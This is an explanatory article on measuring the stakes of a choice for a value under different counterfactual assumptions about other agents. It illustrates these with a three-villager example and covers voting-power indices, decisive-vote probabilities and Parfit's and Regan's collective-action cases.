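# How much a choice matters to a value: the counterfactuals behind the measure

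## What it means for a choice to matter to a value

In decision theory and in ethics, the stakes of a choice for a value are the difference the choice can make to how well that value does. A value here is anything that ranks outcomes by a number, such as a moral theory that scores states of the world, a firm's profit, a robot's goal or one person's interest in getting home dry. To measure the stakes, one works out how well the value would do after each act available to the agent at the moment of choice, then subtracts the worst result from the best.

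Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use versions of this measure to choose between acts, to share out credit and blame, to weigh one value against another and to keep a powerful agent from doing too much. The arithmetic is easy, but other people's acts also affect the value, so anyone comparing an agent's acts has to assume something about what everyone else does in each case. Different versions of the measure make different assumptions, and the same choice can look momentous under one and trivial under another.

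### The formula

Write V for the value and a for an act open to the agent. E[V given a] is the expected level of V if the agent does a, which means the average of V over the possible outcomes, counting each in proportion to its probability. Then

stakes of V = (max over a of E[V given a]) − (min over a of E[V given a])

Stuart Armstrong uses nearly this quantity in a 2018 post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which reports work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Armstrong takes the range between the best and worst expected levels the agent could bring about, and leaves out any value the agent cannot affect.

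The formula uses expected levels, so a choice can have enormous possible outcomes and no stakes. In Baumann's *What's a(t) stake?* (2024), a traveller comes to a fork where one road leads to heaven and the other to hell, with even odds on which is which. The expected level is the same for both roads, so the formula gives zero. It also gives zero when a tornado may flatten a house and nobody can do anything about it. In ordinary speech, a lot is at stake for the owner, and Baumann calls this sense event-stakes. The formula fits what he calls action-stakes, which grow with the gap between the acts.

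The size of the gap depends heavily on which acts count as open to the agent. Adding an act never narrows the gap, and adding one outlandish act can widen it greatly. This is a reason to follow Baumann in counting only feasible acts and leaving out those the person has never considered.

Stakes differ from importance. The importance of a value is the weight someone gives it relative to other values, and it need not change from one choice to the next. A parent may care about a child's health more than anything else and still choose between two paint colours with nothing at stake for the child.

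How much a choice matters to a value is also separate from how well that value is doing. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) measures a person's influence by her menu, the set of outcomes she could bring about by acting differently while everyone else acts the same. It gives the example of a citizen without a vote whose wishes happen to match the majority's. She gets everything she wants, but her menu holds a single outcome. The opposite case is just as common. A patient may be near death, and her survival may depend on which of two drugs she takes.

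### What "given a" leaves open

The phrase "given a" implies a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if something false were true. The agent will perform only one act, so the expected level for every other act must come from something other than observation.

This goes wrong even in simple cases with only one agent. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent that must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If the agent already knows it will take the ten, the probability that it takes the five is zero. The usual formula for probabilities conditional on taking the five then divides by zero, so they are undefined. Demski and Garrabrant also construct an agent that searches for proofs about the results of its actions and ends up taking the five. It can prove that taking the ten would bring nothing, because it will not take the ten, and in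 logic a false premise implies anything.

When a choice involves other people, the counterfactual must also specify what they would do. Game theorists traditionally assume that when one player switches to another act, the other players' acts stay the same. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) treats this as one counterfactual among several. For each state of the world, player and alternative act, it specifies the "closest" state in which the player does that act, and the other players may also act differently in that state. In *Translucent Players* (2016), an ordinary best reply is the special case in which a player's beliefs about the others stay the same when she switches.

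The difference can reverse a decision. Halpern and Pass imagine two firms, each of which could sue the other. Suing brings a small reward, say 1, and being sued brings a large penalty, say 100. If the rival will hold off regardless, suing is better by 1. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the plan leaks and the rival sues in return, the expected penalty is 5, and the firm does better by 4 if it holds off.

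A rule for the others is an assumption of this kind that covers every act the agent might do. With *others fixed*, every other agent acts as they actually do. With *others coordinated*, the others do whatever is best for the value, given the agent's act. With *others responding*, they do what suits their own aims, given the agent's act. A fourth rule treats the agent's act as evidence about the others' acts, as when two people who think alike face the same choice. The expected level is then evidential rather than causal. A causal expected level leaves unchanged all beliefs about things the act does not cause.

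Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), describes similar cases with a project team. One member can expect to do as well as anyone could, by her own standards, if her teammates carry out her every wish, and very badly if they sabotage her. Usually they are pursuing their own goals, and she can expect something in between. Some writers defend always assuming sabotage. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures a person's power by what she can guarantee herself against an adviser who sends whatever messages would hurt her most. Assuming the worst case there is a moral commitment rather than a prediction, because the measure quantifies the republican idea that a person is unfree if someone else could dominate her, whether or not he ever does.

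The evidential rule must be applied with care. Stavrianos's companion post, *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, gives the example of a game in which a referee flips a coin, everyone shouts the result, and everyone wins if it came up heads. If we look only at how often a player wins after shouting "heads", shouting it seems to help, although the coin has already determined the outcome.

### Three people and three jobs

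Ann, Ben and Cal live in a village. Each of them spends the day at the bridge, at the river or at home. Three values score the day:

- Bridge is worth 90 if all three work on the bridge, and otherwise 0.
- Watch is worth 30 if at least one person watches the river, and otherwise 0.
- Promise is worth 10 if Ann is at home, as she promised, and otherwise 0.

The villagers' motives are distinct from the three values. We use the motives to predict what people do and the values to judge the result. Ann gains 30 if someone watches the river and 1 more if she does it herself. Ben gains 30 if someone watches and loses 5 if he works, whether at the bridge or at the river. Cal loses 5 if he works and has no other motive. None of them is motivated by the bridge itself or by Ann's promise.

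Ann watches because it gets her 31, more than anything else could, whatever the others do. Ben then gets his 30 without leaving home, and Cal has no reason to go out, so both stay at home. The day ends with Bridge at 0, Watch at 30 and Promise at 0.

This outcome is stable because it is an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In the terms of *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021), each policy is a best response to the rest. A policy is a plan for what an agent does in each situation it may meet. If nobody can see where the others have gone, each villager meets only one situation, so a policy is just an act. Each villager would lose by moving alone. Ann would drop from 31 to 0 by leaving the river, Ben from 30 to 25 by going to work, and Cal from 0 to −5.

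Now suppose Ben sees what Ann does before he decides. His policy is now to stay at home if Ann is watching and otherwise to go and watch in her place, because 30 minus 5 is better than nothing. Ann could leave the job to him and collect 30. She still prefers 31, so the day goes exactly as before, but what would happen if she did something else has changed.

### Three rules and three rankings

The table gives the level of each value after each of Ann's possible acts, and the gap between the highest and the lowest.

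| Rule for the others | Value | Ann at the bridge | Ann at the river | Ann at home | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed | Watch | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Fixed | Promise | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Coordinated | Bridge | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Coordinated | Watch | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Coordinated | Promise | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Responding, Ben sees Ann | Bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
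| Responding, Ben sees Ann | Watch | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Responding, Ben sees Ann | Promise | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With the others fixed, Watch comes out on top. Ben and Cal are at home, so the river has a watcher exactly when Ann is there. Bridge scores nothing because Ann alone cannot make up a crew of three. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026), a study of agents that get in each other's way as they move about, has a name for this pattern, coupled influence: no member of the group has any effect alone, and the group together does. (The sabotage rule happens to give the same three numbers here, since Ben and Cal could do nothing worse for Bridge or for Watch than stay at home.)

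With the others coordinated, Bridge scores highest, at 90. If Ann goes to the bridge, Ben and Cal can do the most for Bridge by joining her, and if she goes anywhere else they can do nothing for it. Watch falls to zero because either of them can cover the river whenever Ann does not. Each score assumes that Ben and Cal do what is best for that value, so the two scores can assume incompatible actions. If Ann goes to the bridge, the first calculation puts both of them there with her, while the second puts at least one of them at the river. Nothing in Cal's motives would ever bring him to the bridge, so the 90 measures what the three could do together rather than what they would do.

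When Ben sees Ann and responds, her choice matters most to the smallest of the three values, the promise, because only the promise depends on her. If she leaves the river, Ben takes her place, so the river has a watcher whatever she does. Cal never works, so the bridge stays as it is. If Ben could not see Ann, he would stay at home in every case, and the scores would return to 0, 30 and 10. The 30 points therefore depend on Ann's choice only if Ben has no view of the river.

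"Hold the others fixed" has no definite meaning until we specify whether their acts or their policies stay fixed. The third rule, like the first, holds something fixed, since Ben follows the same policy throughout and only the act it leads to changes. So the first rule is not neutral just because it holds things fixed.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis unsuccessfully. If the clinician had overridden the assistant at one particular step, the treatment would have had about an 82 percent chance of success. Roughly 46 percent of the override's effect would have come through the later actions of the clinician and the assistant, and the rest through the patient's condition.

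Triantafyllou and colleagues also found that the total effect does not always equal the effect with everyone's later acts frozen plus the effect that runs through those acts. In the village, suppose Ann goes home. With Ben frozen in his house, Watch drops by 30. Ben's response with Ann still at the river adds nothing, because one watcher is enough. These two effects add up to a loss of 30, but when both changes happen together, the loss is zero.

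The rules also require different knowledge. Acts can be identified from what people did, and possible acts from what they are able to do, but working out responses requires a view of what people want and what they can see. One reader of Stavrianos's post raised this difficulty, arguing that if power is defined partly by others' behaviour, someone has to determine what that behaviour is, which is itself a hard problem.

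### What the number is for

The most direct use of the measure is in choosing an act. Suppose Ann wants the sum of the three values to be as high as possible. If the others' choices are held fixed, she should watch the river, for a total of 30. If Ben and Cal would do whatever raised the sum most, she should go to the bridge, which they would help her mend, for a total of 90. If Ben would see her and respond as he is inclined to, she should go home, because she would keep her promise while he watched the river, for a total of 40. For this purpose there is a right answer, and it depends on what Ben and Cal would actually do.

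Sometimes the options are policies rather than single acts. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single unpredictable theft might do the applicant little harm, but being the kind of person who steals would lose them the job. The choice between policies can therefore matter much more than the choice between acts. Armstrong treats policies as the options for the related reason that they are what an agent really controls.

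People unsure which moral theory is right use stakes to put rival theories on a common scale, which was the purpose of Armstrong's range. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) compares the stakes of a single value under causal and evidential expectation, and the size of the gap also affects which act to choose.

Designers of artificial agents, by contrast, measure how much a choice matters so that they can keep that number small. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2024) considers teams of programs that learn to earn a shared reward. Such a team can come to depend so heavily on one member that this member's failure would ruin the result for everyone. Li and Dennis define a measure of the power one agent has over another's reward, and they penalise the concentration of power during training. Work of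 this kind often also needs a baseline, which is a course of events to compare with the results of an act.

Governments face the same question when they estimate the value of regulations. In the United States, a new regulation normally has to have benefits that justify its costs. *The coordination value of regulation* (2025) argues that analysts go wrong when they value an action by what it is worth when people act separately, because they then miss what people gain by acting together. Bridge is an extreme case. Each villager could truthfully say that a day of work on the bridge is worth nothing to the village, yet an order that sent all three there would bring in 90.

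Counterfactuals also matter for credit and blame. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, consider 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each correctly expects that 10 others will overfish anyway. Each therefore makes almost no difference given what the others do, so a measure that holds the others' choices fixed assigns each of them almost no blame for a disaster they plainly caused. Friedenberg and Halpern consider how hard it would have been for the fishermen to coordinate, rather than assuming full coordination. The group deserves a lot of blame if they could easily have agreed on a limit, but each fisherman deserves very little if no two of them speak the same language. By that test, how far the villagers are at fault for the state of their bridge depends on how hard it would have been to get Cal out of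 the house.

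## 1946 to 1986: One choice among many, from deciding votes to group acts

The first measures of how much one choice matters when many people are choosing came from the study of elections. In a large electorate, a single vote almost never changes the result, so early researchers counted the situations in which it would.

### Counting the situations in which a vote decides

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, proposed the first of these measures in 1946, when many people hoped the new United Nations would grow into a world government. He defined a voter's power as the amount by which her chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half (quoted in Felsenthal and Machover 2004, *Voting Power Measurement*).

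Penrose assumed that everyone votes at random, with yes and no equally likely. A voter with no influence would then be on the winning side half the time by luck. If a voter's ballot decides the result with probability ψ, she always wins in those cases and wins half the time in the rest, so her overall chance of winning is ψ + (1 − ψ)/2, or 1/2 + ψ/2. Penrose's number is the excess over 1/2, which is half the probability of casting a deciding vote. In 1952 he doubled it, making it equal to that probability. In a committee of three that decides by majority, a member casts the deciding vote whenever the other two disagree. This happens half the time, so her power is 1/2.

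If people vote at random, the chance of a tie falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters. With a million voters, it is still about 1 in 1,250. Penrose concluded that a country's voting power in a world assembly should grow with the square root of its population. If one country has four times the population of another, each of its citizens has half the chance of deciding how their country votes, so the country needs twice the voting power in the assembly to compensate.

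Few people noticed Penrose's work, and John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented much of the theory in 1965, after the Supreme Court ruled that each person's vote should be as nearly equal in worth as possible. He counted the combinations of yes and no votes in which a given legislator could change the outcome by changing his own vote. Dividing that count by the total number of combinations gives Penrose's ψ. Banzhaf at first said he assumed nothing about how likely the combinations were, but Felsenthal and Machover point out that he needed such an assumption to justify counting them all equally.

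Shapley and Shubik had taken a different approach in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). They considered every order in which voters could line up behind a proposal one at a time. The pivotal voter in an order is the one whose arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and each voter's index is the share of orders in which she is pivotal. Dubey and Shapley's *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979) calls the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices comparable but not equivalent.

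Felsenthal and Machover trace decades of confusion to the difference between a voter's influence over an outcome, which Penrose and Banzhaf measured, and her expected share of a prize that the winners divide, which Shapley and Shubik measured. Only the shares must add up to 1. In a committee of three, each member's share is 1/3 under either majority rule or unanimity, but her chance of casting the deciding vote is 1/2 under majority rule and 1/4 under unanimity. The Shapley value, the general formula behind Shapley and Shubik's index, later became a way of dividing credit within a team.

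How often a member decides the vote and her share of the total power can move in opposite directions. Felsenthal and Machover describe a body that needs three yes votes and has three voting members and one member without a vote. Each voting member decides in 1/4 of cases and holds 1/3 of the total power. If the fourth member gets a vote, each of the original three decides in 3/8 of cases, but her share drops to 1/4. The relevant number for how much a choice matters to a value is how often the member decides, here 3/8.

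### Votes without power

When voters have different numbers of votes, intuition about their power is unreliable. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) describes a system in which a voter with 12 votes has no more power than a voter with 6. The best-known real case is the original Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, whose six members had 17 votes between them and needed 12 to pass a measure. For each member, the other five could vote in 32 different ways.

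| Member | Votes | Combinations in which it decides | Chance of deciding | Shapley–Shubik share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Italy, West Germany (each) | 4 | 10 | 31% | 23% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 6 | 19% | 15% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Luxembourg could decide a vote only if the states already in favour held exactly 11 votes, which never happened because every other state had an even number of votes. The blog post *Voting power* notes that Luxembourg looked generously treated on paper, since West Germany had about 160 times its population but only 4 times its votes. It also notes that Luxembourg would have gained power if another state with one vote had joined, without any change in its own vote. Belgium had half of West Germany's votes and three-fifths of its power.

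These indices are cases of the stakes formula. If a bill's passage is worth 1 and its failure 0, the expected level after a yes vote minus the expected level after a no vote is exactly ψ. The formula here treats the other voters as choosing at random, rather than as voting the way they actually do.

The same method works for the village. Suppose Ben and Cal each pick the bridge, the river or home with equal probability. If Ann goes to the bridge, both of them join her one time in nine, so Bridge has an expected level of 90/9, or 10, against 0 if she goes anywhere else. If Ann watches the river, Watch has a level of 30. If she does not, at least one of the others goes there five times in nine, for an expected level of 16.7, which leaves stakes of 13.3. Promise depends only on Ann, so its stakes stay at 10. The three values now have nearly equal stakes, and those for Bridge are no longer zero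 because random choice gives even Cal a chance of going to the bridge.

Penrose defended the assumption of random voting because nobody can easily predict the future decisions of an elected representative. This is reasonable for someone designing a constitution, who has to set the voting weights before any particular question comes up, but much less so for someone deciding whether to vote in a particular election.

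### What a deciding vote is worth

For that person the usual calculation multiplies the probability of deciding by the difference a deciding vote would make. Barnett (2020) sets it out in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* for a voter who cares about everybody's good equally. Let B be the total benefit to society if the better candidate wins, d the probability that the vote decides, and c the cost of voting. A deciding vote either breaks a tie or creates one. If a coin toss settles ties, it raises the better candidate's chance of winning by one half, not from nothing to certainty. So voting is worthwhile when

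½ × B × d > c

B grows with the population. In Barnett's illustration, the American government collects about 10,000 dollars a year per citizen, so a candidate who would spend it 5 percent more efficiently is worth 500 dollars to the average citizen. With N citizens, B is 500 × N. If d is 1/N, the two Ns cancel and the vote has an expected benefit of 250 dollars, whatever the size of the country. The expected benefit therefore depends largely on whether the chance of deciding the election is anywhere near one divided by the number of voters.

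The chance of casting the deciding vote was somewhat better in the 2008 presidential election. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated it at 1 in 60 million for the average American and about 1 in 10 million for voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. They multiplied the probability that a voter's state would be necessary for an electoral college win by the probability that the state's vote would be tied in that case. Both probabilities came from state-by-state forecasts based on polls a week before the election.

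In *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours puts the chance of casting the deciding vote in a competitive district at between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. It multiplies 1 in 10 million by the 17.5 trillion dollars that the federal government allocates over four years, and concludes that a voter has "some degree of influence" over 1.75 million dollars. This is generous, since most of the money would go to the same places whoever won, and only the part that differs between the candidates belongs in B.

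Nobody can check such figures against a record of tied presidential elections, because there are none. Barnett suggests counting near misses instead, so that an election won by fewer than 100 votes counts as one hundredth of an election decided by a single vote. In *The Risk of Narrow, Disputable Results in the U.S. Electoral College*, Geruso and Spears (2020) used forecasting models of the 2020 race and a model fitted to elections since 1836 to estimate the chance that a presidential election turns on 150 votes or fewer in one state. They put it at a little under 0.1 percent. Dividing by 150 gives roughly 1 in 150,000 for a single vote. This applies only to a voter in whichever state turns out to be pivotal, and voters do not know in advance which state that will be.

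### Models of the electorate

A very different number circulated among philosophers for years. In *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), Jason Brennan imagined a candidate whose victory would be worth 33 billion dollars, an electorate of 122 million, and a 50.5 percent chance that any given voter supports her. A vote for her then has an expected value of about 5 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰ dollars. Barnett points out that changing the 50.5 percent to 50 makes the same vote worth more than a million dollars.

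Both results come from treating voters as independent tosses of one coin. Over 122 million tosses, the share of heads will be almost exactly the coin's bias. If the bias is 50 percent, a tie is fairly likely, and if it is even slightly off, a tie is all but impossible. The model also implies that a candidate polling at 50.5 percent practically cannot lose, which is absurd for a real election. The mistake is to treat the bias as known. Ord (2023) observes in *Casting the Decisive Vote* that if the bias could lie anywhere between 40 and 60 percent, the chance of casting the deciding vote is again roughly 1 in n, where n is the number of other voters.

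Ord also proves a lower bound on the chance of a deciding vote that needs very little information. The proof assumes that the probability of each possible vote share, drawn as a curve, has a single peak. The peak lies on one side of the halfway mark, or at it, so on the other side the curve never falls as it approaches the middle. The outcomes on that side, about n/2 of them, have a combined probability of at least p, the underdog's chance of winning. The middle is at least as likely as the average outcome on that side, so the chance of a deciding vote is at least p divided by n/2, or 2p/n. This is 1/n in an even race and 1/(5n) when the underdog has a 10 percent chance. Barnett also assumes that upsets tend to be narrow, and gets a bound five times as high.

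In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman welcomes the proof. In the discussion below it, he adds that the chance of a tie in California is far less than 1 in 20 million, although only 15 to 20 million people vote there. This is consistent with Ord's bound, since the underdog in California has almost no chance of winning.

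The assumption most open to doubt is that the distribution of likely vote shares has a single peak. Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, imagine that 4 percent of the voters will do whatever a guru tells them. The leading candidate gets 52 percent if he stays with her and 48 percent if he changes his mind, and a result near 50 is unlikely either way. They find some support for this possibility in research on polling errors and late swings, but they do not know how often real elections look like this. A voter who cannot tell where a second peak might be still seems justified in using a smooth curve, although Liron and Enoch doubt that this kind of ignorance can be combined with the voter's other uncertainty.

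A reader named David raised another kind of objection under Gelman's post. He argued that the whole calculation compares the wrong alternatives. If it were irrational to vote and every rational person stayed at home, the result would be worse than if they had all voted, so it must be rational to vote. Gelman replied that he had no idea whether democracy would work if everybody voted, since this "never happens". Gelman was asking what one more ballot does, given what other people are likely to do, and David was asking what a whole class of voters does. (If David's point is that like-minded people will probably choose as he does, that is a claim about evidence, and a different argument.)

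### Nobody makes a difference

David's complaint is stronger when the numbers are certain. If a proposal passes by 600 votes to 400, no single voter could have changed the result, so everyone's stakes are zero when the other votes are held fixed, even though the 600 together passed it. Derek Parfit collected the clearest cases of this kind in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

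He first rejects an attractive solution, crediting each person with a share of what the group achieves. Suppose floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise them to safety. Three people are already going, and a fifth will go if you don't. You could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If each rescuer counts as saving a quarter of the hundred, you should join, because 25 is more than 10. But then the ten die needlessly, since the miners would have been saved without you. Now suppose there is no fifth person, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share is still 25, so by the same reasoning you should go elsewhere, and the hundred miners die. In both cases, you find the right answer by comparing what would happen if you joined with what would happen if you didn't.

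The next two cases are a problem for that question. Two people, X and Y, shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. If only one of them had held his fire, the man would still have died, so neither, taken individually, has made anything worse. In another version of the mine case, five people stand on the platform when four would be enough to save the miners, so the miners would have lived without any one of them.

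Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if by itself it harms no one. To keep bystanders out of the set, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the result by all acting differently. Without this limit, a passer-by could be included, because the man would be alive if X, Y and the passer-by had all behaved differently. The limit works well for the shooting, where the smallest group is X and Y, but less well for the crowded platform, where the rescue would have failed if any two people had stepped off. Each of the ten possible pairs on the platform is then a smallest group.

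Other cases in the chapter concern effects too small to notice. In one, a thousand torturers each have a victim wired to a machine. Each torturer turns a dial a thousand times, in steps so small that the victim cannot feel any one of them, and by the end the pain is severe. Later, each torturer instead turns every victim's dial by a single step. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought it obvious that the torturers were acting no less wrongly than before.

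Parfit was equally firm that small chances should not be ignored. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he considers engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. Each of a reactor's many components might have such a risk of failing disastrously on any given day, so with enough reactors a catastrophe would happen soon. Ordinary expected value already gives the right answer here, so the example doesn't support a new rule about groups. The case of the two gunmen does support one, because it involves no uncertainty that expected value could account for.

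### Two buttons

Donald Regan had found a related gap in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). In his example, two people, Whiff and Poof, can each push a button or not, and neither can influence the other. The numbers are the total value of each outcome.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. Whiff has done the best he could, given what Poof did, since pushing would have reduced the total from 6 to 0. The same is true of Poof. Each has satisfied act utilitarianism, the theory that one ought to do whatever has the best consequences, but together they have missed the best outcome.

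Telling everyone to do their part in the best joint plan does not help. If Poof is not going to push, Whiff gets 0 by following that advice when he could have had 6. Regan wanted a theory whose followers, however many there are, always produce the best result possible given what everyone else does. He showed that no theory can guarantee this if it only tells people which acts to perform.

The two-button example shows why. The theory must allow Whiff some act, and if Poof does not push, that act can only be leaving his button alone, because pushing would make things worse. The same holds for Poof if Whiff does not push. So when neither pushes, both have done what the theory requires, yet they get 6 when they could have had 10.

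Regan's proposal, co-operative utilitarianism, therefore covers how people decide as well as what they do. Each person should be ready to co-operate, find out who else is ready, work out the best thing the co-operators can do together given how the rest will behave, and then do their part. If Whiff and Poof are both co-operators and recognise each other as co-operators, they push. If Poof is not a co-operator, Whiff is in a group of one and does the best he can given what Poof does. In the village, Ben and Cal have no interest in co-operating to mend the bridge, so Regan's theory does not require Ann to go there.

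### The coordinated rule in two versions

There are two ways to turn these ideas into a measure of stakes, and they are easy to run together. Write V(a, b) for the level of a value when the agent does a and the others do b. In these terms, the version used so far is:

stakes with others coordinated = max over a of [max over b of V(a, b)] − min over a of [max over b of V(a, b)]

The alternative treats the agent and the others as one body and takes the distance between the best and the worst they could do together:

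group range = max over a and b of V(a, b) − min over a and b of V(a, b)

In the village, the group range is 90 for Bridge, 30 for Watch and 10 for Promise. Only Watch differs from its coordinated score, which was 0. Its group range is higher because all three people together could stay away from the river.

The difference is larger in the cases that motivated the rule. In the table below, which also includes Friedenberg and Halpern's lake example, the shooting victim's survival and the fish's survival each count as 1.

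| Case | Others fixed | Others coordinated | Group range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gunmen, either shot kills | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Five on the platform, four needed, 100 lives | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Lake, ten others already overfishing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two buttons, Poof not pushing | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Coordination gives the right answer for the gunmen. If Y did what was best for the victim, he would not shoot, so the victim's survival would depend on X. But coordination still gives the wrong answer for the lake, because assuming that everyone else behaves perfectly can also excuse a person. If the other 99 fishermen did what was best for the fish, one man's overfishing would be harmless, so his stakes are still zero. The same goes for the rescuers, since four ideal colleagues would leave the fifth with nothing to do.

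The group range captures all four cases, but it is the same for every member, so it no longer describes anyone in particular. Cal's figure for Promise would be 10, although he can neither keep nor break Ann's promise. Enlarging the group can raise the figure but never lower it, and a passer-by merely counted as one of Parfit's gunmen would get a score of 1 along with them. The group range therefore needs an account of who belongs in the group, such as Parfit's smallest group or Regan's willing co-operators, and a further step from what the group can do to what one member should do.

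### Professor Procrastinate

The obvious objection to both versions is that Ann cannot choose for Ben and Cal. If they are going to stay at home, she cannot get the 90 points for Bridge, and a measure that credits her with them could lead her to go to the broken bridge alone.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the most useful test of this objection in "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986), although their example is about only one person. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best course would be to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would never write it, and only his habit of putting things off would stop him. If he declines, the editor will find another reviewer who is nearly as good. The question is whether he should accept.

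Using Regan's numbers again, accepting and writing is worth 10, declining 6, and accepting without writing 0. If the professor goes by what would actually happen, he compares 0 for accepting with 6 for declining, and declines. If he goes by the best he could do after each answer, accepting is worth 10, so he accepts. Jackson and Pargetter call the first view actualism, which they defend, and the second possibilism. The professor's later self corresponds to Poof in Regan's case, and possibilism applies the coordinated rule to one person's own future acts.

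Possibilists reply that actualism lets people off too lightly. The professor's only excuse for declining is a fault of his own, and he could overcome it. This is a fair point about the professor, but it does not apply to the village, because Cal's laziness is not Ann's fault and she cannot overcome it by trying harder. Someone could therefore accept possibilism about their own future and still refuse to count on Cal. So the coordinated rule is, if anything, harder to defend as advice to several people than as advice to one person about their own choices over time.

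Jackson and Pargetter answer the feeling that something must be wrong with a professor who simply declines. In their view, it is also true that he ought to accept and write. Accepting is one option and accepting-and-writing is another, and each has to be judged by what would happen if he took it. The two verdicts don't contradict each other, even though he can't accept and write without accepting. The same can hold for a group. The three villagers together ought to go to the bridge, but Ann, given how the others will behave, ought not to. Bridge's 90 is then the stakes of the village's choice, and it is a mistake to treat it as the stakes of Ann's.

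Ann may have other acts open to her, such as knocking on Ben's door or offering to pay Cal. If those would work, they belong on her list, and part of the 90 becomes available to her without any special rule for the others. Regan's procedure allows for this, since a co-operator must first find out who is willing to co-operate.

### Thresholds

Many philosophers hoped to avoid group acts by treating the hard cases as elections in another form. Shelly Kagan gives the best-known argument in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011). In his example, a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25, so one purchase in 25 triggers an order. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to be ordered, so each chicken bought leads to one more ordered, on average. This is the same calculation as Barnett's, with a sales threshold in place of the tie.

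Kagan extends the argument to effects that nobody can notice. If turning the dial a thousand times takes a victim from no pain to agony, he argues, some step must make a difference that the victim could report. So the harmless torturer, like the customer, risks taking a step that makes a difference.

Julia Nefsky's reply, "Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm" (2011), compares this to the puzzle about the heap. Enough grains of sand make a heap, but it is doubtful that any single grain turned a non-heap into a heap. Pain may be vague in the same way, in which case there is no threshold for an act to cross. Her "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017) suggests that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome does not depend on it. The act helps if, at the time, the outcome might still fail to come about for lack of enough acts of that kind. On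 this account, a person who adds water to a tank for thirsty strangers is helping them as long as the tank might still end up with too little water, and she has a reason to add hers even if no one could notice the difference.

Mark Budolfson disputes the arithmetic instead in "The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response" (2019). Kagan assumes that a customer is equally likely to be at any point in the count. But real supply chains have stock, waste and slack, and a customer may have good reason to think that the next threshold is a long way off. Her expected effect may then be much smaller than the average effect per chicken. Likewise, the voter in California knows roughly where the vote will end up, and it is nowhere near a tie.

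That seems right, but how much it matters for chickens depends on how producers respond to demand, which economists have measured. The argument gives no reason to think that expected effects are always tiny, just as the low odds of casting a deciding vote in California don't show that nobody's vote counts in New Hampshire. When an outcome has a real threshold and the count is uncertain, individual stakes and a sensible forecast of what others will do can explain most of what group acts were supposed to explain. This doesn't apply to the gunmen, because everyone knows exactly how many bullets there are.

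### "What if everyone did that?"

People who have never heard of Regan use something like the coordinated rule when they ask this question. In the village, the question means moving all three people at once. Bridge is at 90 when everybody is at the bridge, Watch is at 30 when everybody is at the river, and Promise is at 10 when everybody is at home. Each value is at 0 in the other two cases, so the stakes are 90, 30 and 10. These match the group range only because no value in the village needs people in different places. A village that needed one person at the bridge and two at the river would do badly whenever everyone did the same thing.

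In "The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment" (2020), Sydney Levine and colleagues tested how far this kind of thinking shapes moral judgment. Adults read about people who fish in the same lake. A new, more powerful hook has come on the market. The lake can withstand a few people using it, but the fish would disappear if many did. One man decides to use the hook, and the participants judged whether this was morally acceptable. The experimenters varied how many of the others would like to use it too, but in every version the one man's use would do no harm.

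Participants found using the hook less acceptable when many others were interested in using it too. A person who judged only by consequences, holding others' behavior fixed, should have given the same answer each time, and so should a person who followed a fixed rule about hooks. Levine and colleagues built a model that compares what would happen if everyone who wanted to use the hook felt free to do so with what would happen if nobody did. It predicted participants' answers better than the alternatives they tried. Children showed a comparable pattern.

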